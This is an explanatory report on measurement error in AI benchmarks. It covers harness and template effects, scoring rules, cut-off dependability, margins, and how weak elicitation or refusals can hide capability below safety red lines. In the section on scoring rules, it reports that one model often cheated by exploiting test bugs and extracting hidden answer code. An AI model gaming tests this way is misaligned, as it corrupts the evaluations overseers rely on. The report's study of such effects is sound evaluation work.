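Zhu reports every column except the generalizability coefficient, which follows from his variance components. The residual includes the interaction between response and phrasing, so the coefficient is 0.994/(0.994 + 0.090), or 0.917, in each of the first three rows. Across those rows, Φ falls from 0.886 to 0.721 as the phrasing effect grows from small to large.

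In the last row, the judge always gives the same response the same score under the same phrasing. Repeated runs would agree perfectly and the ranking would be perfect, but the level of the scores would still depend on the phrasing the developers chose.

The published Φ of 0.721 is higher than the 0.686 given by the averages in the third row because Zhu calculated Φ for each simulated study and then averaged the results, and an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. Φ varied widely between studies because three phrasings are very few for estimating a variance. In the last scenario, its 5th percentile was 0.667 and its 95th was 0.988.

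The simulation illustrates the arithmetic but provides no evidence about how large phrasing effects are for real judges. Zhu did not measure them and names this as the main limitation of his study.

### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. ARC Prize's best result was 62.7% under one harness, with effort set to "max", and 99.9% under the other, with effort set to "high". When both harnesses use the same setting, the gain is 35.9 points at "max" (62.7% to 98.6%), 45.1 at "high" (54.8% to 99.9%) and 80.5 at "low" (17.5% to 98.0%), so the harness's effect varies even for a single model.

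GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, has a similar pair of scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that made the games harder for Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

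Sol gained 25.0 points and Astra 35.9 at the same "max" setting. If the two pairs of scores were fully comparable, they would suggest a shared shift of about 30 points and an interaction that adds about 5 points for Astra and subtracts about 5 for Sol. The pairs are only roughly comparable, because Astra played a different set of games, which ARC Prize keeps semi-private, and the two improved harnesses may differ in detail. The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios, since Sol's score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by 57%. Astra could not have gained more than 37.3 points.

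Both are also OpenAI models. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their reasoning as a conversation goes on, so a harness that discards that reasoning may handicap them more than models trained differently. A shift shared by two models from one developer could therefore still be an interaction between model and harness on a leaderboard that includes other developers' models.

ARC Prize defended its official harness as the fairer one for comparisons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the remaining dispute is over whether ARC Prize ran OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If so, the official harness did not test both companies' models under quite the same conditions, and part of what looked like a shared shift would have affected the ranking.

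Conditions can differ even within the Standard harness column. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model, which was tested only at the "high" setting because the testing window was short. Astra's 62.7% is 32.5 points higher, but Astra scored 54.8% at "high", which reduces the lead to 24.6 points. Even that comparison is approximate, since each developer decides what "high" means for its own models.

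Someone who reads only the Standard harness scores would rank Astra above Opus 5 and Opus 5 above Sol, but would have no reason to suspect that Astra's score could rise by 36 points or more. With a cut-off of 80%, Astra fails at every effort setting under the Standard harness and passes at every setting under the other harness. Neither score is simply the correct one, because they are useful for different questions. In safety tests, the choice depends on how hard the testers should try to bring out a model's best performance.

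### Scoring rules and faulty tests

A change in the scoring rule can change a result even when the model's behaviour stays the same. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

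| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

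The effect of the scoring rule is mostly an interaction with the model, because the rule makes no difference to a model that never cheats. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas the highest estimate would put it far ahead of its rivals. METR doubts that Sol is far ahead, citing Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. METR also believes that scaffold prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so the effect of the scoring rule may depend on the template.

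METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A few months earlier, it had corrected a mistake in the regularization, a part of the fitting that pulls estimates towards a default value. Barry (2026) reports in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that the correction lowered the published horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

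A correction of that size can reverse the ranking of two models only if their horizons were already within 25% of each other. It can more easily change whether a model passes a fixed threshold. A model with a published horizon of nine hours would have passed an eight-hour threshold before the correction, but could have dropped to 7.2 hours after it. The correction also made progress look slightly slower, because it lowered the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones.

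METR's intervals are wide even for models that don't cheat. In a comment on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, someone who writes as a member of METR's staff agrees that the intervals are large but attributes this mainly to uncertainty about the set of tasks. The commenter adds that differences between models are therefore generally significant. Generalizability theory supports this reasoning as long as the tasks affect all models alike. A set of tasks that happens to be easy lengthens every model's horizon, so each horizon is uncertain but the comparison between models is still sound. The reasoning fails for a case like Sol's, where much of the uncertainty concerns one model.

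Programming benchmarks usually score solutions with automatic tests. In March 2026, METR found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions by recent AI agents that had passed the tests. If the share were exactly half for every model, test scores of 80% and 60% would become 40% and 30% under human review. The order would stay the same and the gap would halve, but both models would fail a 50% cut-off. If maintainers rejected one model's code more often than another's, the order could change too.

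Tests can also be too strict and reject correct solutions. If this happens with 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, a model able to solve 80% of the tasks would score about 72, and a model able to solve 40% would score about 36. The stronger model still ranks higher but misses a cut-off of 75 that it should have passed. No model can score more than 90 unless it produces the particular solutions that the faulty tests accept. A model that saw those solutions in training might do that, and Messing notes that SWE-bench solutions have leaked into training data. That model could gain up to ten points on its rivals, which would turn a shared shift into an interaction.

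### Why one model is not enough

When testers change a condition, say from template t to template u, model m's score changes by

$$X_{mu} - X_{mt} = (\nu_u - \nu_t) + (\nu_{mu} - \nu_{mt})$$

The first bracket is the shared shift and the second is the model's own interaction. Astra's gain is one number that combines both, so separating them requires results from other models.

The split doesn't matter for the level of Astra's own score, because both brackets count as absolute error. A company that needs Astra to reach 80% is equally misled by a 36-point shift whether or not other models shift too. The split does matter for comparing Astra with other models, or for using Astra's gain to predict another model's score under the new harness.

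Testing several models under both conditions separates the shared shift from the interactions. The models' average change estimates the shared shift, and the spread of the changes around that average shows how large the interactions are, provided there are enough items or repeated runs to keep chance variation small. The spread also shows whether the average change could be used to correct the score of a model that has taken only the old test. This correction would have worked well for the ImageNet classifiers, but not for Gringras's sycophancy scores under map-reduce.

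Testing more models improves the estimate of the difference between two particular templates, but estimating how much templates differ in general requires testing more templates. Zhu's simulated studies show that three templates reveal little about this variation.

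## Judging one model against a cut-off

A company that requires at least 80% on a benchmark usually has to judge a model from one score, and the model's universe score may be on the other side of the cut-off. Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed the dependability index in 1977, along with a version for tests with a cut-off. That version describes how well a test works for a whole group of models, but the verdict on a single model depends on the absolute error in points and on how far the model is from the cut-off.

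### The index for a cut-off

The index is written Φ(λ), where λ is the cut-off and μ is the models' average universe score:

$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2(m) + (\mu - \lambda)^2}{\sigma^2(m) + (\mu - \lambda)^2 + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

The numerator of Φ(λ) is the mean squared distance of the models' universe scores from the cut-off. The denominator is the same quantity for their observed scores, which adds the absolute error variance. If the cut-off equals the average score, Φ(λ) equals Φ, its lowest possible value.

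Brennan derives the formula from agreement between repeated tests. Suppose one model takes two tests with independently drawn items and templates, and we subtract the cut-off from each score and multiply the two differences. With a cut-off of 80, scores of 84 and 83 give 4 × 3 = 12, while scores of 84 and 78 give 4 × (−2) = −8. The product is positive if both tests lead to the same verdict, and it then grows as the scores move away from the cut-off.

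The average of this product over all models and all pairs of tests is $\sigma^2(m) + (\mu - \lambda)^2$, because the errors in the two tests are uncorrelated and drop out. Agreement would be greatest if the second test always repeated the scores of the first. The errors would then be identical, and the average would also include $\sigma^2(\Delta)$. Φ(λ) is the actual agreement as a proportion of this maximum.

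Some of that agreement is due to chance. If the average model is far above the cut-off, even the scores of two different models will usually agree, and the average product of their signed distances from the cut-off is $(\mu - \lambda)^2$. Subtracting this chance agreement from the numerator and the denominator gives plain Φ.

The table applies the formula to the invented benchmark with 500 items and one template, where the average is 0.70, the variance component for models is 0.0100 and the absolute error variance is 0.001697. The last column assumes that universe scores and errors are both roughly normal.

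| Cut-off | Φ(λ) | Absolute standard error (points) | Models that get the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.855 | 4.1 | 88% |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 4.1 | 92% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 4.1 | 98% |

The test is equally precise in every row, so a model one point from the cut-off is as hard to judge in the last row as in the first. Φ(λ) rises only because the cut-off moves away from the average model, which makes most models easy to judge.

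In practice, the testers know only the observed average. Its squared distance from the cut-off tends to be too large because the error in the average adds to it, so Brennan subtracts the variance of that error. For 20 models on the invented benchmark, the error has a standard deviation of 3.9 points. About 60% of the error variance comes from using a single template and about a third from having only 20 models. If the observed average were 0.75, the correction would lower Φ(λ) for a cut-off of 0.80 from 0.88 to 0.87.

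### Φ(λ) is not a success rate

At a cut-off of 0.80, Φ(λ) is 0.92 and 92% of the verdicts are right, but the two figures match by coincidence. When the cut-off is at the average, a worthless test has a Φ(λ) of 0, yet half its verdicts are right.

Zhu compared the index with actual decisions on the 180 science answers that his judge had marked. An answer passes if it contains at least a set number of the ten elements. Because Zhu knew which verdicts were right, he could also calculate the index for a perfect judge.

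| Pass mark (elements) | Judge's verdicts that were right | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.741 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.608 | 0.673 |

Φ(λ) is 0.22 to 0.38 below the judge's success rate. At pass marks of 4 and 5, Φ(λ) is higher for the fallible judge than for the perfect one.

Part of the gap arises because Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances, not a probability. The rest arises because Φ(λ) treats the ten elements as a sample. Another ten might have given the same answer a different total, and the index includes that difference as error even if the judge makes no mistakes.

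Zhu separates the two causes with the Livingston–Lewis procedure, which estimates the probability that an answer's verdict matches its true score over all the elements the list could have contained. Φ(λ) was 0.14 to 0.24 below this estimate. The estimate was 0.08 to 0.17 below the judge's success rate, mainly because it also counts the choice of elements as error. Even for the perfect judge, the estimate was only 0.75 to 0.85.

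Zhu needs the known answers to check whether a judge marked these ten elements correctly. But a company that uses a benchmark to predict how a model will do on new questions should count the choice of questions as a source of error.

### Why the other models matter to the coefficients

Like the coefficients in the one-facet example, Φ(λ) depends on which models took the test. In the next table, only the set of models changes. The close rivals again have a standard deviation of 2 points, so their variance component is 0.0004.

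| Models tested | Generalizability coefficient | Φ | Φ(λ), cut-off 0.80 | Absolute standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide field, average 0.70 | 0.935 | 0.855 | 0.92 | 4.1 |
| Close rivals, average 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 4.1 |
| Close rivals, average 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 4.1 |

The same test looks excellent or nearly useless by Φ(λ), depending on which models are tested. It would still place about 64% of the rival models in the last row on the correct side of the cut-off.

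A model can score well on a dimension where the generalizability coefficient is low. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had language models judge how 49 other models behave in conversations about grief, loneliness and similar troubles. On the safety_calibration dimension, the coefficient was only 0.60. Nearly all the models scored close to the top of the scale, so there was little difference between them to detect, although the judges did not disagree unusually. This makes it hard to rank the models on safety, but it isn't a problem for someone who wants every model to clear a moderate cut-off.

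The coefficient can also rise because the models' scores are more spread out, even when no individual measurement is more precise. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), differences between models made up 0.8% of the variance in the reported number, and Φ was 0.014. The coefficient for generalising across model families under one wording of the prompt was practically zero (0.00002). It rose sharply when a family with scores in a different range was added, so the paper presents this analysis only as a sensitivity check.

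G was only 0.251 for the five models in Gringras's scaffold study. When he resampled the models, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, G exceeded 0.70 in 18.4% of the resamples.

The coefficient depends on what counts as a model, even when the scores are the same. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. On MT-Bench, the coefficient for one judge and unlimited items was 0.600 when the configurations counted as separate systems, but 0.404 when the 14 models were the object of measurement.

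Lee and Harris describe the standard error of measurement as relatively insensitive to the group that takes the test. It still depends somewhat on the group, since a field of similar models might also have smaller interactions. They also point out that a standard error is in the units of one scale, so it can't be compared directly with the standard error of another test. In Anand's study, the detectable difference was 1.24 points on his own set of items and 0.63 on MT-Bench, but relative to the spread of the systems, his own set was better. Comparing the difference with the spread matters when choosing a benchmark to rank models, but a cut-off is on the benchmark's own scale, so points are the right unit for it.

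### The chance of a wrong verdict

If errors are roughly normal, the chance that a model with universe score $\mu_m$ scores below the cut-off is

$$P(\text{fail}) \approx N\!\left(\frac{\lambda - \mu_m}{\sigma(\Delta)}\right)$$

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a given value. With one template and a standard error of 4.1 points, a model with a universe score of 82 is 2/4.1, or 0.49, standard errors above a cut-off of 80. It fails 31% of the time. A model at 78 passes equally often. With the same 500 questions under five templates, the standard error is 2.2 points and both figures fall to 18%. A model at 90 fails less than 1% of the time, even with one template.

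The normal approximation is good for the error from the 500 questions, because an average of many answers is close to normal. It is less safe for the error from the template. With only one template there is nothing to average, so the approximation holds only if template effects are themselves roughly normal. If a few templates were very bad and the many others harmless, large errors would be more common than the formula predicts.

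Repeating a test can give false reassurance. Lee and Harris distinguish classification consistency, which is whether a second test would give the same verdict, from classification accuracy, which is whether the verdict matches the true score. Two tests of the model at 82 agree 57% of the time if they use different items and different templates. If they use the same template, they agree 80% of the time, but each verdict is still correct only 69% of the time. The template's effect is in both scores, so both verdicts are often wrong together.

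The calculation so far starts from the universe score, but a company knows only the observed score. Suppose a model scores 82 under one template. If the company assumes nothing beforehand, the chance that the model's universe score is below 80 is again 31%. But if the model comes from the wide field, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, high scores are more likely to include some luck. The best estimate of its universe score is then 70 + 0.855 × (82 − 70), or 80.3, where 0.855 is Φ. The chance that its universe score is below 80 rises to 47%.

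Other models matter if the company lets them shape its expectations. Whether it should is debatable, because a new model from a leading developer is hardly a random draw from past models, and its developer could fairly object to a fail based on other models' weakness. The choice matters less with a better test. With five templates, the two estimates of the risk are 18% and 25%.

### Kane's error-tolerance ratio

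Kane's error-tolerance ratio divides the typical error by the error that a particular use can bear. Each is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. For a cut-off, the tolerance is the distance between a universe score and the cut-off, so the ratio over a whole group is

$$E/T = \frac{\sigma(\Delta)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(m) + (\mu - \lambda)^2}}$$

Brennan works this out for the blood-pressure study of 40 people. For systolic pressure in the laboratory, with a cut-off of 120 and two readings per person, the absolute standard error was 3.42 millimetres of mercury. The variance component for people was 125.33 and the average reading was 124. After the correction for error in the average, which is 3.86 here, the tolerance is

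$$\sqrt{125.33 + (124 - 120)^2 - 3.86} = 11.72$$

The ratio of error to tolerance is 3.42/11.72, or about 0.29. For a single reading at home, the ratio is 1.33, so the typical error is larger than the typical distance from the cut-off. It takes ten readings at home to bring the ratio down to 0.41, the value for a single reading in the laboratory.

The invented benchmark also has a ratio E/T of 0.29 at a cut-off of 0.80. Φ(λ) equals 1/(1 + (E/T)²), so it is about 0.92 for both tests. In this form the ratio also summarizes a group, so it hides the same differences between individuals. Someone whose true pressure is 150 is almost nine standard errors from the cut-off, while someone at 122 would test on the wrong side of it about 28% of the time.

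But Kane allows any tolerance that suits the purpose. In some essay examinations, for example, an essay is marked again when two marks differ by more than one point, and Brennan suggests a tolerance of one point for these. To judge one model, the tolerance can be that model's own distance from the cut-off. The ratio of error to tolerance is then 4.1/2, or about 2.1, for the model at 82 and 4.1/10, or 0.41, for the model at 90. If errors are normally distributed, the ratio must be at most 0.61 to keep the risk of placing the model on the wrong side of the cut-off at 5% or less.

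For the model at 82, that means a standard error of 1.2 points. With 500 questions, no number of templates is enough, because the choice of questions alone contributes 1.3 points. With 1,000 questions, it would take 25 templates, with every question asked under every template, for a total of 25,000 answers. A company might reasonably decide that a model so close to the cut-off isn't worth that many answers, and record the result as undecided.

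### Error at different score levels

The 4.1-point error is an average over models, so the error for a particular model may be larger or smaller. The error at a given score level is called the conditional standard error of measurement. Gui (2026) notes in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* that the professional standards for educational testing require testers to report it at several score levels unless they have evidence that it is constant.

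For right-or-wrong questions, the error in a model's score varies with its true accuracy. If a model would answer a share p of all possible questions correctly, the variance of its score on 500 randomly chosen ones is p(1 − p)/500, which is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. Template effects probably shrink towards those extremes too. The next table assumes that a template shifts the log-odds by the same typical amount at every accuracy level, with the size set to match the invented benchmark at 70%.

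| Universe score | Error from questions and chance (points) | Error from the template (points) | Conditional standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 70 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 82 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 98 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the error is 3.1 points instead of 4.1, the model at 82 falls below the cut-off 26% of the time instead of 31%. For a hospital that requires 90% on its medication questions, the average error would be about twice the actual error near the cut-off.

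The normal approximation also becomes inaccurate near the ends of the scale. Suppose a company allows a model an error rate of at most 0.1%. On a test of 500 questions, a single mistake is an error rate of 0.2%, so only a perfect score passes. A model with five times the permitted error rate passes 8% of the time, and a model with half the permitted rate fails 22% of the time. The binomial distribution of the number of mistakes is a better choice in such cases, because it gives exact probabilities when answers are independent.

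Error can also depend on the material. Gui trained 24 automatic essay-scoring systems by combining each of six text encoders, which turn an essay into numbers, with each of four methods for turning those numbers into a mark. All 24 marked two essays by each of 300 learners of English. Φ for a learner's score, averaged over the whole design, was 0.76.

Gui then divided the essays into three groups by how unpredictable their vocabulary was and treated the essay as the object of measurement. Φ was 0.876 for the most predictable essays, 0.867 for the middle group and 0.838 for the least predictable. The 95% interval for the difference between the most and least predictable groups was 0.002 to 0.080. When Gui grouped the essays by vocabulary alone, without using the systems' scores, the interval just included zero (−0.002 to 0.066). The effect is small and not quite certain, but it was in the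 same direction in most of Gui's checks, including those that removed the influence of essay length.

Φ also depends on how much the essays in a group differ, so a lower Φ doesn't prove that the error in points is larger. A company concerned about one kind of input would learn more from the absolute standard error for that kind.

Models also differ in how sensitive their scores are to the scaffold. A standard error averaged over all models would be far too small for a model like DeepSeek V3.2, whose TruthfulQA score depended heavily on the scaffold in Gringras's study.

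### When there is only one template

These calculations need more than a single run with one template. The 500 answers show how much scores vary between questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, but not how much they vary between templates. With that standard error, the model at 82 appears to have a 16% chance of failing instead of 31%. A company could use the template variance from an earlier study if the new model and benchmark are similar to those in the study.

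Alternatively, the testers can measure the absolute error without testing any other model. Suppose they split the 500 questions at random among five templates, 100 to each. The group averages differ because of the templates, the questions and chance, so their spread reflects all three sources of error. If the averages are 88, 79, 85, 75 and 83, the overall score is 82 and the standard deviation of the five averages is 5.1. Dividing by the square root of five gives an absolute standard error of 2.3 points.

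An estimate from five numbers is itself uncertain, so the testers should use the t distribution, which allows for this, instead of the normal one. Anand gives the same advice for detectable differences calculated from very few items. The 95% lower bound on the universe score is then 2.13 standard errors below the observed score instead of 1.64. In this example the bound is 77.1, which is below the cut-off of 80. The factor would be 2.92 with three templates and 6.31 with two, so a design with only two templates can rarely show whether a model meets the cut-off.

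### Margins

A false pass, where a model below the cut-off gets through, seldom costs the same as a false alarm, where a good model fails. Let q be the probability that the model's universe score is at or above the cut-off, given its test result. Passing it has an expected cost of 1 − q times the cost of a false pass, and failing it has an expected cost of q times the cost of a false alarm. Passing is cheaper if

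$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false pass}}}{C_{\text{false pass}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Let q be the probability that the model's true score is above the cut-off. If a false pass and a false fail cost the same, q must exceed 50% for the model to pass, and the company can use the cut-off as it stands. If a false pass costs four times as much as a false fail, q must exceed 80%, and if it costs 19 times as much, q must exceed 95%. With a standard error of 4.1 points and no prior assumptions about the model, the observed score must be 3.5 points above the cut-off to meet the 80% requirement and 6.8 points above it to meet the 95% requirement.

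This extra distance is the margin. If a safety rule requires a score to stay below a cut-off, the score must be below it by at least the margin. The next table shows the effect of the 95% rule.

| Test | Score needed to pass | Model at 78 passes | Model at 82 fails | Model at 90 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, no margin | 80 | 31% | 31% | 0.8% |
| One template, with margin | 86.8 | 1.7% | 88% | 22% |
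| Five templates, no margin | 80 | 18% | 18% | under 0.01% |
| Five templates, with margin | 83.6 | 0.5% | 77% | 0.2% |

With one template, the margin almost eliminates false passes but fails more than a fifth of the models that are ten points above the cut-off. Testing with five templates reduces that share to 0.2%. With either test, models only slightly above the cut-off usually fail, and the company can avoid this only by accepting more false passes.

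The margin assumes that a model is tested once against one requirement. If a developer may retest with new questions and a new template until the model passes, a model with a universe score of 78 will pass a cut-off of 80 within three attempts 68% of the time when there is no margin. Several simultaneous requirements, such as one for each benchmark on Gringras's scorecard, make a model that should pass more likely to fail. If the errors were independent, a model with a universe score of 82 on four benchmarks, each with a cut-off of 80, would fail at least one of them 78% of the time.

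A margin also can't replace correcting a known bias. For example, nearly all the errors of Zhu's lenient judge were in favour of passing. A company using this judge should correct for the leniency first, then add a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

Anyone judging a model against a cut-off should decide beforehand how to count missing results. Zhu could not read the judge's output for 30 of the 210 answers. At a pass mark of five elements, the judge was right on 92.8% of the 180 answers with readable output. When Zhu counted each unreadable output as a wrong decision, the figure for all 210 was 79.5%. When he counted them as rejections, it was 85.2%, because some of those answers deserved to fail.

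## Safety red lines: average or best performance

The earlier cut-offs were levels a model had to reach. A safety red line is a level a model must not pass unless its developer takes extra precautions, because above it the model could, for example, help someone make a weapon or break into well-defended computers. A test that is ten points too hard for every model would make a hospital reject some good models, but with a red line, it would make some dangerous models appear to be below it.

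### Thresholds in words

OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target, given only a general goal. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), this wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still applied it in October 2026.

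A company can't read "many" or "well-protected" directly off a benchmark score, so it has to weigh its evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that early results for GPT-6 Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. Developers publish the evidence for such decisions in a system card, a safety report on a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for evaluations "used to assess" the biological thresholds and for evaluations "used to inform the assessment" of the Critical cyber threshold. The second wording suggests that no single score determines whether a model has reached the threshold.

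Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar judgement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 across many tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

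Under Anthropic's rule, a serious weakness can keep a model below the line however well it does elsewhere, whereas in Gringras's composite safety score a strong result on one benchmark could make up for a weak one on another. Anthropic's rule makes sense if the danger is a model that replaces scarce experts, which is how Anthropic explains the decision, but less sense if the user already has the skill that the model lacks.

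The next release shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such a judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's tests of teams doing research tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below CB-2. thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed it.

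Google DeepMind (2024) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to severe harm. The company planned "early warning evaluations" that would alert it before a model reached one. The *Frontier Safety Framework* now also has Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger an assessment and precautions before a model reaches a critical level. These lower thresholds serve as a margin.

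### The European code and its safety margin

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, who can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, developers must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above anything the model has reached.

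Developers who sign the code must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must give details of it in a report to the EU's AI Office. The code does not say how large the margin should be. It lists the uncertainties that the margin should cover:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have drawn out less than the model can do, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past
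- safeguards may fail, or someone may disable them

The absolute standard error covers almost none of these uncertainties, because it describes how far a score would move if the testers drew other items and templates from the same universe, and most of the uncertainties concern conditions outside it. The 6.8-point margin for the invented benchmark allowed for one randomly drawn template. It would not have covered the 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI changed two harness settings.

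A developer could estimate how large the margin should be by retesting its older models with today's methods and measuring how far their scores rise above the ones it relied on at release. If the typical rise is eight points, a margin of three is too small. The developer would need to retest several models, because one model's rise combines a shift shared by all the models with an effect specific to that model.

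### Thresholds with a number

Most of the thresholds above have no number, but Anthropic uses one for automated AI research. Anthropic reports that its internal measures for Opus 5.5 do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development, and that the model is far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

According to thezvi, METR has since estimated that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate is for an unreleased model. Mythos 5.2 comes from a different model, but thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the line, and thezvi argues that METR's estimate rules out any confidence in that decision.

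An estimate of 1.9 with a range up to 3 doesn't show whether the factor is above or below 2, so the right decision depends on which of the two a company has to prove. The speed-up also depends on the company's staff, its tools and how it divides the work, so another company might get a different factor from the same model.

The AI Act has a threshold that is much easier to measure. It presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A developer can count these quite accurately, and prompts and scaffolds don't affect the count. But the count is a poor measure of what the model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, though they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind. They asked the Commission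 to consider thresholds based on capability, which would be more relevant but harder to measure.

Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated research and for new weapons. Raising a threshold between two releases affects the verdict in the same way as making the test harder for every model.

### How a weak test hides a dangerous model

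A weaker scaffold that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change the ranking or the generalizability coefficient. Suppose the red line on a test of a dangerous skill is 75, and two models score 84 and 78 with a good scaffold built by experts. With the weaker scaffold they score 74 and 68, so neither triggers precautions, and the mistake can't be detected from those scores alone.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and the elicitation gap is how far its performance in an ordinary test falls short of that. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the safety organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail a task when testers simply ask, but succeed with better tools and scaffolding. The paper concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is only about one test configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them.

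In the examples of the two-facet design, a template was as likely to raise a score as to lower it. A weak scaffold mostly lowers scores, because it can hide a skill but can rarely create one. A lenient judge, leaked answers or cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, but if a test of a dangerous skill is free of those faults, its score is best read as a minimum. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins for this reason. A lower bound above the red line shows that the model has crossed it. If the lower bound is below the line, we can't tell whether the model has crossed it without estimating how far its ability exceeds the score.

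Models also refuse dangerous tasks, and a refusal can look like inability. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training. Under the European Commission's chapter, evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same underlying model in several configurations, from no biological safeguards to all of those in the public product. Reporting only the average of the results with no safeguards and with all of them would show neither what the model can do nor what the public can get from it.

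Refusals also differ between models, because each developer trains refusal behavior separately. Their effect on scores is therefore partly an interaction, and it can distort the ranking of models by capability as well as the comparison with a red line.

### The average and the maximum

A universe score is an average, but a red line usually concerns what a model can do in capable hands. Let $\mu_{mt}$ be model m's score under template t, with enough questions that their difficulty and chance no longer matter, and let $\mu_m$ be its universe score. Its best score over k templates is

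$$\max_t \mu_{mt} = \mu_m + \max_t(\nu_t + \nu_{mt})$$

More templates make the estimate of $\mu_m$ more precise, but they don't bring it any closer to the maximum.

On the invented benchmark, $\sigma^2(t) + \sigma^2(mt)$ is 0.0009 + 0.0004 = 0.0013, so one model's scores vary across templates with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If template effects are normally distributed and someone draws ten templates independently, the best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the model's mean, or about 5.5 points. The table gives the figures for other numbers of templates. Its last column is for a model with a universe score of 70 and a red line at 75.

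| Templates tried | Expected lead of the best over the average (points) | Chance that at least one score is above 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 35% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 50 | 8.1 | 99% |
| 100 | 9.0 | over 99.9% |

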